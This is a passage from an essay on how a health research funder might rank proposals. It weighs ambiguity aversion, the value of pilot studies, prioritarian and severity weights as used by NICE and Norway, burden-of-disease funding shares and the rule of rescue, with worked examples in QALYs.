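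Ellsberg also saw that his rule would tend to favour familiar activities over innovations, even when the familiar ones carry a high risk. He wrote that some people might like that and others might want to reverse the rule. A funder that exists to support new ideas has an obvious reason to want it reversed.

Ambiguity aversion can also favour action. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, show that ambiguity aversion makes a doctor more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, since leaving a sick patient untreated could be the worse mistake. Similarly, a funder that doesn't know how dangerous a new infection will become might pay for vaccine research out of caution.

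### What people choose when health is at stake

Doctors show a preference for known odds. Saposnik, Sempere and colleagues (2017) surveyed 96 neurologists in Spain for *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis*. When asked to choose between a treatment with a 50% chance of survival and one whose chance was partly hidden, 73.7% chose the known odds. In the matching question about money, 59.4% did.

The neurologists also read 20 case histories, and 68.8% of them failed at least once to move a patient to a stronger treatment after a relapse and new brain lesions. The figure was 86.4% among those who had chosen known odds in all nine questions about money, and 63.5% among the rest. This fits Ellsberg's prediction that ambiguity aversion favours the current course, but the evidence is weak. Only about 22 neurologists had chosen known odds every time, and aversion in the health questions, which ought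 to be more relevant, had no clear link with the failure to change treatment. The team included a researcher from the drug company Roche, and it counted staying with the current drug as the error.

Attema and colleagues studied gains and losses separately. They asked 65 students in Rotterdam to imagine having a disease that would leave them 50 more years of life if they took a drug. The students chose between drugs that might lengthen or shorten those 50 years. Some choices gave an exact success rate, such as 50%, and others gave a range, such as 30% to 70%. The students treated ranges much like exact rates when the drugs could only add years, but ranges made them more pessimistic, especially about unlikely losses, when the drugs could take years away. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* summarises a vaccination study by Ritov and Baron that also found ambiguity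 aversion where the unknown was a risk of harm.

Failed research usually leaves patients no worse off than before, so the project with unknown odds offers them an unlikely gain. Attema and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments often preferred unknown odds when a gain was unlikely, so a designer can't assume that patients would want the system to penalise the project. Still, the students' choices were hypothetical, and the lowest range they saw was 0% to 20%, much wider than the project's 0.5% to 5%.

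The largest of these studies measured how much ambiguity aversion individuals have. Korem, Duek and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes*, tested 66 people in person and 332 online. Participants chose between a certain result and a treatment that might do better, with outcomes ranging from slight improvement to complete recovery. A grey bar hid part of the odds in some questions. The team assumed that people reduce an ambiguous chance as follows:

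perceived chance = midpoint − *b* × (half the width of the range)

A person with *b* = 0 uses the midpoint, and one with *b* = 1 uses the worst case. People who were more averse in the medical questions were also more averse in similar questions about money, though the link was about half as strong online as in person.

The formula scores Unknown below Likely when *b* exceeds 0.56. Korem and colleagues used an average of about 0.65, taken from earlier experiments, as the starting assumption for their model. A funder with that value of *b* would choose Likely. But the experiment used chances centred on 50%, and people seem to treat ambiguity differently when the chance of a gain is small, so 0.65 would be a poor default for a system that judges long shots.

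### When a pilot can reveal the odds

A patient often has to choose a treatment with the information available today, although some tests help. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* gives the example of lung function tests before surgery, which help doctors judge the risk of complications. A research funder usually has more time and more ways to learn, so it can investigate unknown odds.

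Funding the whole project is a slow way to learn its odds. If its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, a failure lowers the probability that 5% is right only from 50% to 49%, because the project would probably have failed either way. After 20 failures of projects with the same odds, that probability would still be 28%.

A pilot can do much better by testing the step that the experts disagree about. Suppose the project involves a drug that may or may not reach the brain. If it does, the chance of success is 5%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.5%. A cheap experiment can settle the question. If the drug reaches the brain, the funder pays for Unknown odds and expects 3,000 QALYs. If it doesn't, the funder pays for Likely and expects 900. Before the result is in, the plan is worth

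0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 900 = 1,950

Without the pilot, the best choice is Unknown odds, with 1,650 expected QALYs. The pilot therefore adds 300 expected QALYs, and a risk-neutral funder should fund it if the same money would produce fewer than 300 elsewhere. If money spent elsewhere produced QALYs at the same rate as Likely, the funder could spend up to about £3.3 million on the pilot.

The pilot is valuable only because it might change the funder's decision. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, its value falls to 165 QALYs. At 80% its value is 30 QALYs, and below about 78% it is worth nothing, because the funder would do better to back Unknown odds whatever the result. A funder that routinely pays for pilots without asking what result would change its mind will waste money on some of them.

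Unknown odds can be an advantage when a test could reveal more about them. Suppose another project also offers 60,000 QALYs, but its chance of success is known to be 2.75% and no affordable test could improve that estimate. It is worth 1,650 QALYs. The project with unknown odds has the same average chance of success, but a free pilot raises its value to 1,950 QALYs. The exploration bonus in the bandit problem also comes from the chance to learn about unknown odds.

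The choice of rule affects the pilot's value as much as it affects the ranking. The table gives the best plan's score with and without a free, perfectly accurate pilot, again rounded to the nearest ten.

| Rule | Without pilot | With pilot | Value of pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,650 | 1,950 | 300 |
| Smooth model, square root | 1,300 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Smooth model, logarithm | 950 | 1,640 | 690 |
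| Worst and best mixed, *a* = 0.8 | 900 | 1,320 | 420 |
| Worst case | 900 | 900 | 0 |

Moderate ambiguity aversion makes the pilot more valuable because the pilot removes the ambiguity that the funder dislikes. This agrees with Snow's (2010) result, cited by Attema and colleagues, that the value of information rises with ambiguity aversion in models like the smooth one.

The strict worst-case rule is the exception. In the worst case, the pilot shows that the chance is only 0.5%, and the funder ends up with Likely's 900 QALYs, which it could have had without the pilot. The funder will therefore refuse the pilot if it costs anything. It will face the same range next year and refuse again, so it will never learn whether the project deserved support. A funder that likes the worst-case rule for £10 million grants could avoid this by judging pilots on their average value. It could also narrow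 the range of beliefs it considers. If it accepts that there is at least a 20% chance that 5% is right, the plan with the pilot is worth at least 1,320 QALYs, and the pilot is clearly worthwhile.

### When reviewers can't give a meaningful estimate

For some proposals, such as early exploration of a new field, nobody can give a meaningful probability, even a range as wide as 0.5% to 5%, or list what the research might find. Franzoni and Stephan warn that reviewers will often produce a number anyway. They describe two proposals that are both given a 20% chance of success, one because its method has worked about 20% of the time and the other because the reviewer guessed. The funder can't tell from the scores which estimate has evidence behind it.

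One recommendation is that reviewers assess their own knowledge before they score a proposal, and that funders set aside proposals that nobody is competent to score. An AI system also needs the option not to score a proposal, since a language model too will give a percentage for almost anything if asked for one. The system could ask the model for a range and the evidence behind it, and pass the proposal to a separate process when there is no evidence.

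If the value of success is clear but the odds aren't, Franzoni and Stephan would rank the proposals by potential value, drop the least valuable, and offer the rest staged funding. IceCube began roughly this way. In 1988 the US National Science Foundation gave the team $50,000, through a scheme that didn't require outside review, to study how clear the polar ice was. If the odds are clear but the value isn't, as with an archaeological site that certainly contains something, Franzoni and Stephan suggest a small grant for a preliminary look, followed by an ordinary evaluation. It would be hard to set a milestone for such a project in advance.

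Ranking projects by potential value alone rewards exaggerated promises even more than ranking by expected value does, because it doesn't discount them by the probability of success. Small initial grants limit the damage, because the funder spends £50,000 on an exaggerated promise instead of £10 million. The funder would still need someone to check that each project could plausibly deliver its promised benefit if the research worked.

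When both the odds and the value of a project are unknown, Franzoni and Stephan would skip project-by-project review, since experts would put a lot of effort into judging very little information. They suggest giving universities and institutes a block of money for open-ended work, which might later produce proposals that reviewers can judge. All of this advice was untested when they wrote it. If a funder uses a system to rank proposals, making these block grants means deciding how much of the budget to leave out of the ranking before the system scores anything.

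## Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

The rules so far deal with chances, known or unknown, and count a QALY the same whoever gains it. Many people think this equal weighting is wrong. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Millum defends a moderate version in which the size of the benefit matters too, so a big gain for a fairly healthy person can still outweigh a small gain for a very sick one.

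A simple prioritarian rule values each life at the square root of its lifetime QALYs. Moving one person from 16 QALYs to 25 raises the value of that life from 4 to 5, and moving another from 64 to 81 raises the value from 8 to 9. The two gains count the same, although the better-off person gets 17 QALYs and the worse-off person only 9.

A prioritarian takes the square root of each person's lifetime well-being and adds up the results. Patients who are equally badly off therefore count equally, however many of them there are. Taking the square root of a project's total benefit, by contrast, is hard to defend, because the last patient cured gains as much as the first.

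### How priority differs from caution

Both prioritarians and risk-averse people use curves that flatten, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Take a hundred patients who would each have 16 lifetime QALYs, and a treatment that gives each of them an even chance of 33 more. In one version the patients' luck is independent, so about half of them gain. In the other the treatment works for everyone or for no one, which is closer to how research succeeds or fails. A prioritarian who looks at how each patient might end up gives both versions the same score:

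100 × (0.5 × √49 + 0.5 × √16) = 550

A funder that counts every QALY equally but follows Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² scores the independent version at about 1,560 and the all-or-nothing version at 825. Unlike the prioritarian, this funder cares how much the total varies.

Their positions are reversed when there is no risk. Suppose two projects are each certain to produce 1,000 QALYs, one for people who have been ill all their lives and the other for people who have mostly been well. The prioritarian prefers the first, while the cautious funder has no reason to prefer either. A funder can hold either attitude or both, so a ranking system needs a separate setting for each.

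### Weighting prospects or results

Priority for the worse off bears on risk when a badly off person faces a gamble. Suppose someone who would otherwise have 16 lifetime QALYs can get either 15 more for certain or a 50% chance of 33 more and otherwise none. A funder can take the square root of the person's expected lifetime QALYs, which philosophers call the ex ante approach, or take the square root of each possible lifetime total and then average, which is the ex post approach.

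| | Sure gain of 15 | Even chance of 33 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post | √31 = 5.57 | (√49 + √16) ÷ 2 = 5.50 |
| Ex ante | √31 = 5.57 | √32.5 = 5.70 |

The ex post funder chooses the sure gain and the ex ante funder chooses the gamble.

The main argument for ex ante weighting is that the gamble gives this person more QALYs on average, 16.5 against 15, and affects nobody else. It seems odd to withhold the better prospect from someone because they are badly off. The patient might be cautious and prefer the sure 15, but the funder should learn about that preference from patients instead of building caution into a theory of fairness.

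The argument against ex ante weighting involves a second patient in the same position. A coin toss will give one of them 33 QALYs and the other nothing. Each patient has the same prospect as before, so the coin toss scores 11.40 ex ante, compared with 11.14 for giving both patients 15 QALYs. But whoever wins, one patient will end up with 49 QALYs and the other with 16. If the funder had known the winner in advance, it would have scored that result at 7 + 4 = 11 and chosen the sure gains. It therefore chooses the coin toss knowing that it will judge the result worse than the alternative.

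An ex post funder never does this, because it scores how lives actually turn out. But it sometimes chooses an option that gives every patient fewer expected QALYs.

For most research, the choice between ex post and ex ante weighting matters less than these examples suggest. Suppose everyone with either disease would otherwise have 16 lifetime QALYs. As in the earlier example, each cure adds 10 QALYs, so Long shot could help 10,000 patients and Likely 100. Long shot scores 220 to Likely's 99 ex post, and 249 to 100 ex ante. Both margins are at least as large as the one on unweighted QALYs, so a funder can't reject Long shot on the grounds of priority for the worse off unless Likely's patients are worse off than Long shot's. The two approaches differ more when a treatment would transform each patient's life, as a cure for a fatal childhood disease might.

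### Severity weights in England and Norway

Health systems rarely calculate anyone's lifetime QALYs. They classify diseases by severity and attach a multiplier to each class. In 2022 NICE introduced a multiplier of this kind, the severity modifier, for its decisions about new treatments. The calculation is set out by Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide that NICE funded and that has had updates as recently as September 2026. Analysts estimate how many QALYs patients would have over the rest of their lives under current care, and how many other people of the same age and sex would have. Two measures of severity follow:

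absolute shortfall = QALYs of the general population − QALYs of the patients

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs of the general population

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 85% | under 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

Wailoo's example is a group of 20-year-olds who would normally live in full health to 80. Their disease halves their quality of life and kills them at 70, so they can expect 25 more QALYs instead of 60. That is an absolute shortfall of 35 QALYs and a proportional shortfall of 58%. NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year in its appraisals, which shrinks the absolute shortfall to about 13. These patients would therefore get a weight of 1.2, although the undiscounted shortfall of 35 looks like more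 than enough for 1.7.

The shortfall includes only future health, so a person who has been ill since childhood gets no extra weight for those years. A prioritarian concerned with whole lives would find this hard to accept. In 2014, a Norwegian government commission proposed counting lifetime health, but critics objected, and a second group recommended absolute shortfall the following year.

The two measures also treat age differently. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues (2026), in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculate that from about the age of 62 an average person has fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so older patients can almost never qualify on absolute shortfall. In the NICE decisions they studied, the patients' average age was under 20 in every case with an absolute shortfall above 18. Under proportional shortfall, an 80-year-old who is about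 to die counts the same as a child who is about to die, because both lose 100% of their remaining health. NICE uses both measures and so avoids choosing between two ideas of who is worse off.

NICE chose its weights and cut-offs mainly to keep spending steady, so 1.7 is a poor measure of how much more a QALY matters to someone who is very ill. Under an earlier rule, NICE gave about 1.7 times the usual weight to treatments that added at least three months of life for people with less than two years to live. It designed the new scheme to keep the average weight per decision about the same. Wailoo and colleagues found that the average was 1.116 across 464 decisions before the change and 1.125 across 91 after it. Only 11% of the later decisions got the full 1.7, and 65% got no extra weight.

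Sharp cut-offs also give similar patients different weights. A drug combination for one type of advanced lung cancer would probably have qualified for extra weight under the old rule, but it received none under the new one because the patients' proportional shortfall was just below 85%.

The public may want a more generous scheme. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* describes a survey of 997 people in England and Wales, who on average thought a disease was "severe" at a proportional shortfall of about 50% and "very severe" at about 65%. NICE requires 85% and 95%. The drug industry's trade association paid for the research, according to pharmacy.biz's *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions*, and its members would gain from looser cut-offs. This is a good reason to wait for another study, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. After a public dialogue, NICE recommended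 a study to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and said it planned no immediate changes. The main phase began in January 2026, and NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date for the final report.

Norway raises the price it will pay per QALY instead of multiplying the QALYs, which has the same effect. It sorts diseases into six classes by absolute shortfall alone. Bjørnelv and Aas (2023), in *Kostnadseffektivitetsanalyse*, give the proposed range as 275,000 kroner per QALY for a shortfall below 4 QALYs and 825,000 for a shortfall of 20 or more. Tranvåg and colleagues (2022) express the six classes as weights of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. Norway has twice as many classes as NICE, starts giving extra weight at much milder diseases, and has a higher maximum weight. A disease with an absolute shortfall of 10 QALYs, as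 each country measures it, has a weight of 1.8 in Norway and usually gets no extra weight from NICE.

This priority means that other patients lose health. If 275,000 kroner buys a QALY elsewhere in the health service, other patients lose three QALYs for each one that Norway buys at 825,000. In *Opportunity costs and cost-effectiveness thresholds*, Haukaas, Bjørnelv and Aas (2026) doubt that the lower figure is well founded. It began as an English estimate, which converted to 215,000 kroner, and officials raised it to 275,000 at their discretion. At 215,000, the loss would be nearly four QALYs for each one gained. Haukaas works for AstraZeneca, and the other two are academics. All three want an estimate from Norwegian data, which Norway's parliament has also requested. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that drug companies are pressing for higher thresholds because Norway had not adjusted the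 range since 2015.

For the research funder, Severe disease's 600 expected QALYs become:

| Weight | Source | Weighted QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | NICE, middle class | 720 |
| 1.7 | NICE, top class | 1,020 |
| 1.8 | Norway, third class | 1,080 |
| 3.0 | Norway, top class | 1,800 |

If the patients in the other projects get no extra weight, a weight of 1.7 lifts Severe disease above Likely's 900, but a weight of 1.2 does not. Choosing Severe disease over Likely would give the funder 300 fewer unweighted QALYs. Even with Norway's highest weight, Severe disease stays below Long shot's 2,000. The 40 patients in Rescue would presumably qualify as severe too, but a weight of 3.0 brings that project only to 360. Any further claim they have because somebody can name them is separate from severity.

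A severity weight has less effect when the funder is also cautious. For a risk-neutral funder, a weight of 1.7 puts Severe disease ahead of Likely. Under *p*², Severe disease scores 300 and Likely scores 810, so the same weight raises Severe disease only to 510, and the funder would need a weight above 2.7 to change the order.

Fixed weights also determine whether a funder takes a gamble, though perhaps nobody intended them to. A prioritarian curve gives less weight to each further QALY as a patient's life improves, while NICE's weight of 1.7 applies equally to the first QALY a patient gains and the last. For the person choosing between a sure 15 and an even chance of 33, multiplying by 1.7 gives 25.5 for the sure gain and 28.05 for the gamble. A funder that uses NICE's weights therefore takes the gamble, as an ex ante prioritarian would.

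### A severity premium from people's own caution

Some economists justify giving extra weight to severe disease without appealing to fairness. A healthy person choosing health insurance doesn't know which illness they will get. If a small improvement would mean more to them in very poor health than in nearly perfect health, they would want their insurer to spend more per QALY on severe illness. Lakdawalla and Phelps (2023), in *The Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE) Model for Measuring the Value of Gains*, turn this reasoning into a method for valuing treatments.

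In standard cost-effectiveness analysis, a rise in quality of life from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Lakdawalla and Phelps replace quality *H* with a utility *W*(*H*), whose curve can flatten as health improves. A person whose curve flattens is risk-averse about quality of life. If *W* is the square root, for example, they would prefer a sure quality of 0.5 (utility 0.71) to a coin toss between 0.2 and 0.8 (average utility 0.67).

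The value of a small gain in quality, compared with its value in a standard analysis, is then

multiplier = *ω* × *W*′(untreated health) ÷ *W*′(full health)

*W*′ is the slope of the curve, or how much a little extra health adds at that point. The number *ω* measures how fast utility rises with health when health is full, and for a square root it is 0.5. The multiplier becomes 0.5 ÷ √*H*:

| Quality of life without treatment | Multiplier |
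|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.0625 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, a standard analysis overvalues treatments for mild illness and undervalues those for very severe illness. It is right only when quality of life without treatment is 0.25. A different curve would change that value, so the results depend on how well researchers can estimate the curve.

This premium applies mainly to quality of life, because Lakdawalla and Phelps, like most health economists, assume that people are risk-neutral about their chances of survival. Suppose a disease leaves patients in full health until it kills them within a few months. NICE could give their QALYs a weight of 1.7, because they lose nearly all their remaining health. The risk-adjusted method would give no premium to extra months of life for these patients. The choice of method can therefore affect which diseases get extra weight, as well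 as how much they get.

In a standard analysis, an extra year of life counts as 0.64 QALYs for someone whose permanent disability keeps their quality of life at 0.64. Disabled people have long objected to this. Lakdawalla and Phelps also add a multiplier for disability, which is 1 ÷ √0.64 = 1.25 when utility is the square root of quality. The year itself has a utility of √0.64 = 0.8, so with the multiplier it counts as 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the same as a year for anyone else.

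Another adjustment lowers a treatment's value when its effect on quality of life is unpredictable and raises it when there is some chance of an unusually good result. This adjustment concerns the risk a patient faces in taking an existing treatment. The method still treats the chance that a research project will produce the treatment as an ordinary probability, so adopting the method doesn't settle how a funder should view Long shot's 2% chance.

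Lakdawalla and Phelps offer their method as a replacement for severity weights, writing in *Health Technology Assessment With Diminishing Returns to Health* that it removes the need for "ad hoc exceptions" for severe disease. A funder that uses both will probably count severity twice. Suppose all the projects' benefits are small gains in quality of life, and that patients would otherwise live at a quality of 0.25 in Long shot and 0.0625 in Severe disease. The risk-adjusted method leaves Long shot at 2,000 and doubles Severe disease to 1,200. If the funder also applies NICE's severity weight of 1.7, Severe disease rises to 2,040 and ranks first.

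A prioritarian could reply that fairness is a reason to help the very ill beyond what people would want for themselves. That position is coherent, but it doesn't justify multiplying by 1.7. NICE set that number to match an old budget, and nobody has shown that it reflects only this additional concern for fairness. An AI system that collects benefit estimates from published studies could easily count severity twice, because some estimates may already include a severity weight. It should record the unweighted QALYs and every multiplier separately.

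### Sharing a research budget by burden of disease

Severity weights apply to estimates of what a project would achieve. Critics of research funders often start from the diseases instead, and complain that spending doesn't match the harm each disease does. The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this complaint into a "fair-share principle", under which each disease's share of research should match its share of the suffering caused by disease, leaving aside how tractable each disease is. He was responding to estimates that less than 10% of the world's health research spending went to conditions responsible for 90% of the disease burden.

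Researchers usually measure burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Under the fair-share principle, many small harms can therefore count as much as a few terrible ones. Wang points out in *On the unfairness of the “fair-share principle” for health research* that in 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If all these conditions were equally tractable, the principle would give back and neck pain almost as much funding as malaria and tuberculosis combined, even though back and neck pain isn't fatal.

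Millum uses a simple model to show that strict proportionality gives too little money to severe diseases. There are 100 patients and $12 million to spend. Each patient with the severe disease loses 40 DALYs, and each with the milder one loses 20. Every $1 million spent on a disease saves each of its patients one DALY. The last three columns show how many DALYs the patients still lose after the money is spent.

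| Severe patients | Milder patients | Proportional split | All on severe | All on milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 75 | 25 | 2,685 | 2,600 | 3,200 |
| 25 | 75 | 1,840 | 2,200 | 1,600 |

In the top row, every way of spending the money saves the same number of DALYs, so a prioritarian would spend it all on the patients who are worse off. In the middle row, the proportional split leaves more total illness than spending everything on the severe disease and does less for the worst off. Reducing total illness and helping the worst off conflict only in the bottom row, where the proportional split is a compromise. Millum concludes that funding should follow burden, but with extra weight on the diseases that are worst for each patient.

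In the top two rows, the model's best policy is to give the milder disease nothing, which is more extreme than Millum's weighted version, which would still give it something. Millum answers that real research doesn't produce such uniform gains. Discoveries about one disease help with others, and nobody can predict where the breakthroughs will come, so funders should spread their money.

Diminishing returns make the case more precisely. Suppose that doubling the spending on any disease always removes the same share of its burden. The split that removes the most severity-weighted burden is then

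spending on a disease = budget × (its burden × its severity weight) ÷ (the sum of burden × severity weight over all diseases)

This is exactly Millum's view. In the top row, a weight of 1.7 would raise the severe disease's funding from $8 million under the unweighted split to about $9.3 million. The formula is right only if returns fall off in this way, and equally fast for every disease. It is a reasonable default for a funder that knows how much harm diseases do but little about which research would help. A funder that already has estimates for its projects, like the ones for Severe disease and Likely, should use them because they are better information than the burden figures.

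Wang objects that the principle can't guide anyone because Millum never says how large the severity weight should be. This is less of a problem when choosing between particular projects. Severe disease ranks above Likely once the weight exceeds 1.5, so the funder only has to decide whether its weight is above or below that number. A system could report the number and leave the judgement to the funder.

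Wang's point about cost is harder to answer. A research question can be tractable but still very expensive to study, as with some cancer research that needs costly radioactive materials. Spending a fair share of the budget on it might then improve health very little. Kitcher and Millum both make allowances for scientific opportunity, which is different from value for money.

The burden figures also depend on which population and year the funder chooses. Tuberculosis accounts for 0.08% of DALYs in high-income countries and nearly 2% worldwide, so its fair share of funding depends on whose health the funder is responsible for. Dementia caused 3.5% of deaths in 2016, and the World Health Organization projects 7.1% for 2060. Since research takes years to reach patients, Millum argues that funders should use the burden expected when the benefits arrive. The same applies to severity weights, because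 a disease that is severe today may have a good treatment by the time a project finishes.

Other funders' spending can change whether a disease counts as neglected. UK government funders spent 13.2% of their disease-specific health research money on cancer in 2018, while cancer caused 19.7% of the country's DALYs. Charities spend heavily on cancer, and including their money raises its share to about 26%, without counting drug companies. It is therefore hard to judge a single funder's fair share without data on everyone else's grants. Funders also owe different things to different people. *Health Research Priority Setting*, Millum's earlier work with Leah Pierson, analyses these duties and concludes, among other things, that a charity should keep to the mission it has announced to its donors and patients.

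Despite these problems, comparing funding with disease burden is a useful check on a system that learns from past decisions. In the United States, cystic fibrosis has received about three times as much federal research money per patient as sickle cell disease, though the two diseases reduce the length and quality of patients' lives to a similar degree. A model that learned to predict past awards could repeat that gap, and would be scored as accurate for doing so if it were tested on how well it agreed with past panels.

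Wang's broadest objection is that burden data list diseases and their immediate causes but leave out poverty and bad housing, which contribute to many diseases. The data therefore can't be used to work out a fair share of funding for research on them. A funder that estimates QALYs project by project can avoid this problem. If better housing would prevent some asthma, heart disease and depression, reviewers can weight each gain by the severity of the disease, add up the results, and compare the total with Severe disease or Likely in the usual way.

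## Deciding whether identified patients come first

No severity weight used in England or Norway puts Rescue ahead of Likely, so a funder that still wants to back Rescue needs a reason other than how ill its 40 patients are. The usual reason is that they are identified patients, people known now as individuals, such as a child in hospital today. Statistical patients are people who will benefit but whom nobody can name yet.

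### What the rule adds to severity

In 1986 the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save identified patients in immediate peril, even when others lose a great deal as a result. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that Jonsen, who had worked on assessments of new medical technology, saw that officials would refuse a treatment that improved lives because it cost too much, but not one that saved lives. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) quotes Jonsen's view that the impulse has great moral significance but can become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". Officials in Oregon encountered this impulse a few years later, when they ranked health services by cost-effectiveness alone and then had to reorder much of the list because the public and policymakers wanted appendectomies ranked above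 tooth capping.

People who invoke the rule usually mean that the patients are identifiable, the danger is immediate, the harm is severe, and no other treatment exists. A severity weight already measures severity directly and largely accounts for the lack of other treatments, because patients lose little health under current care if a good treatment exists. It captures immediacy less well. NICE gives its top weight to patients who are about to die, but also to an otherwise healthy 20-year-old with three years to live.

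A severity weight is the same whether or not the patients are identified. A funder that already uses one should therefore ask how much more it would pay because it knows who the patients are, and perhaps add a little for urgency. If it adds a multiplier for "rescue" as a whole, it counts severity twice.

Identifiability is also the hardest of the four to defend. Charlton borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Terry Q. is lying injured in a wrecked car at a particular street corner, and according to traffic records, someone else will have a similar crash tomorrow. Almost everyone feels more for Terry, but tomorrow's victim will be just as badly hurt. Tony Hope, a professor of medical ethics at Oxford, considers several reasons for favouring the identifiable patient and rejects them all. In *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, Sinclair (2021) thinks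 there may be an obligation to rescue people from imminent death at great cost, but denies that identifiability explains it.

### How Australia and England have handled it

Australia has put the rule in writing. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) recommends which medicines the government should subsidise. Under PBAC's *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* (2016), four conditions must hold together:

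- No other treatment for these patients exists in Australia.
- The disease is severe, progressive and likely to cause early death.
- Very few patients have it.
- The medicine improves their health enough to count as a rescue.

None of these conditions requires anyone to know who the patients are. A small number of patients takes the place of identifiability.

The committee considers the rule only when it would otherwise reject a medicine, and decides whether the rule is a strong enough reason to change its mind. It deliberately keeps the conditions narrow, because the more medicines qualify under the rule, the less weight it can carry for each. One awkward result is that once one medicine qualifies, a second for the same disease can't, because patients now have an alternative. Australia runs a separate Life Saving Drugs Programme. Its entry criteria include that a drug works but has failed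 the cost-effectiveness test for ordinary subsidy, according to a review of the programme on the website of Rare Voices Australia (2026), a group for people with rare diseases.

In England, NICE put the question to its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) reports that 21 of the 27 members wanted to allow some exceptions. The other six argued that the health service has no duty to save life at any cost. NICE didn't follow the majority. Its *Our principles* explains that NICE "cannot apply" the rule, because it must also consider patients "who are not known and not represented" and who would lose the money. But NICE defines the rule as helping an identifiable person "no matter how much it costs", which few defenders of rescue would accept. The philosopher Dan Brock's definition, quoted in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, requires only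 rescues "at reasonable cost".

NICE also runs a programme for treatments of very rare diseases, under which it accepts prices of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Charlton examined the 13 drugs it had appraised by 2021. Ten treated diseases that shorten life considerably, and ten probably added at least five QALYs per patient, compared with about 0.5 for a typical new medicine. The most common of the diseases affected about 250 people in the UK, and one company expected to treat a single patient a year. Patients and carers give evidence in these appraisals, so committee members hear from a large share of the people who would benefit but from none of those who would lose. Charlton estimates that the health service gives up between 6 and 60 QALYs elsewhere for each one it gains through the programme.

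Charlton concludes that NICE acts in line with the rule of rescue, though probably not because of it, and that it had never fully explained its reasons for doing so. NICE approved all 13 drugs. In July 2023, however, it turned down afamelanotide, which prevents harmful reactions to light in people with a rare disorder, because even the most optimistic estimates put its cost above the programme's range.

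NICE has since been more open about its reasons. In *Highly specialised technologies* (2025), which sets out the criteria for entering the programme, NICE says it wants to encourage research on very rare diseases and make access fairer, and concedes that every approval takes resources from activities that would produce more health overall. This partly answers Charlton, but it doesn't explain why these patients' QALYs should be worth up to ten times the usual price.

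### Individuals, groups and who can complain

In *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya (2008) think a humane society should let clinicians depart from cost-effectiveness for an identified patient. But they doubt that national policy should exempt a whole group of unidentified people from opportunity cost, which is the benefit other patients lose when the money goes elsewhere. Unlike a doctor pleading for a patient they are treating, a committee that approves a drug for a disease is choosing between groups made up mostly of strangers.

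PBAC's rule and NICE's programme both make the kind of group exceptions that Cookson and colleagues question. Rescue is harder to classify because its 40 patients are identified, but a funder comparing £10 million grants is setting policy, and nobody on its panel is treating those patients.

The best-known philosophical defence of putting identified patients first comes from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh one person's very large one, although the larger group can prevail when the objections are similar in size. In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Verweij (2015) tests whether this reasoning supports the rule, using a choice between treating patients now and preventing deaths later.

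The answer depends on when people make their complaints. Suppose Likely would give 10 QALYs each to 100 people, and that those 100 will come from a million people who are healthy today. Each of the million stands to gain, on average,

0.9 × (100 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10 = 0.0009 QALYs

or about eight hours of healthy life. Each patient in Rescue has a 30% chance of 10 QALYs, an average of three years. No healthy person's complaint about losing eight hours compares with that, so Rescue wins.

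But 100 of the million will fall ill, and each of them will then have as much at stake as a patient in Rescue. If contractualists count the complaints these people will have once they are ill, they have a reason to choose Likely, because there are more of them than there are patients in Rescue. It doesn't matter that nobody can name them yet, because Scanlon's theory is based on the reasons anyone in a given situation would have.

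A defender of rescue could answer that counting future complaints in this way would make society absurdly cautious. An aircraft crash will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint against air travel is far stronger than any passenger's complaint about staying at home. Verweij agrees that banning flights would be unreasonable, but points out that the natural explanation for this adds up the small benefits to millions of travellers. Contractualists can't add up benefits across people, so they can't use this explanation to defend rescue.

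Favouring identified patients also makes a person's claim depend arbitrarily on when they fell ill. If a funder sets its budget each January and favours patients it can identify then, someone whose illness begins in February has a weaker claim than someone equally ill whose illness began in December.

Verweij finds more promise in solidarity. In 2010, rescuing 33 miners trapped 700 metres underground at Copiapó, Chile, took 69 days and cost $10 million to $20 million. Spending the money on safer mines instead might have saved more lives, but the government would have abandoned people whom the whole community was standing by. Verweij doubts that this carries over to health care, because few communities see a rare disease as a threat to all their members. Solidarity also favours people who are popular or have influential families, which is a poor basis for dividing public money.

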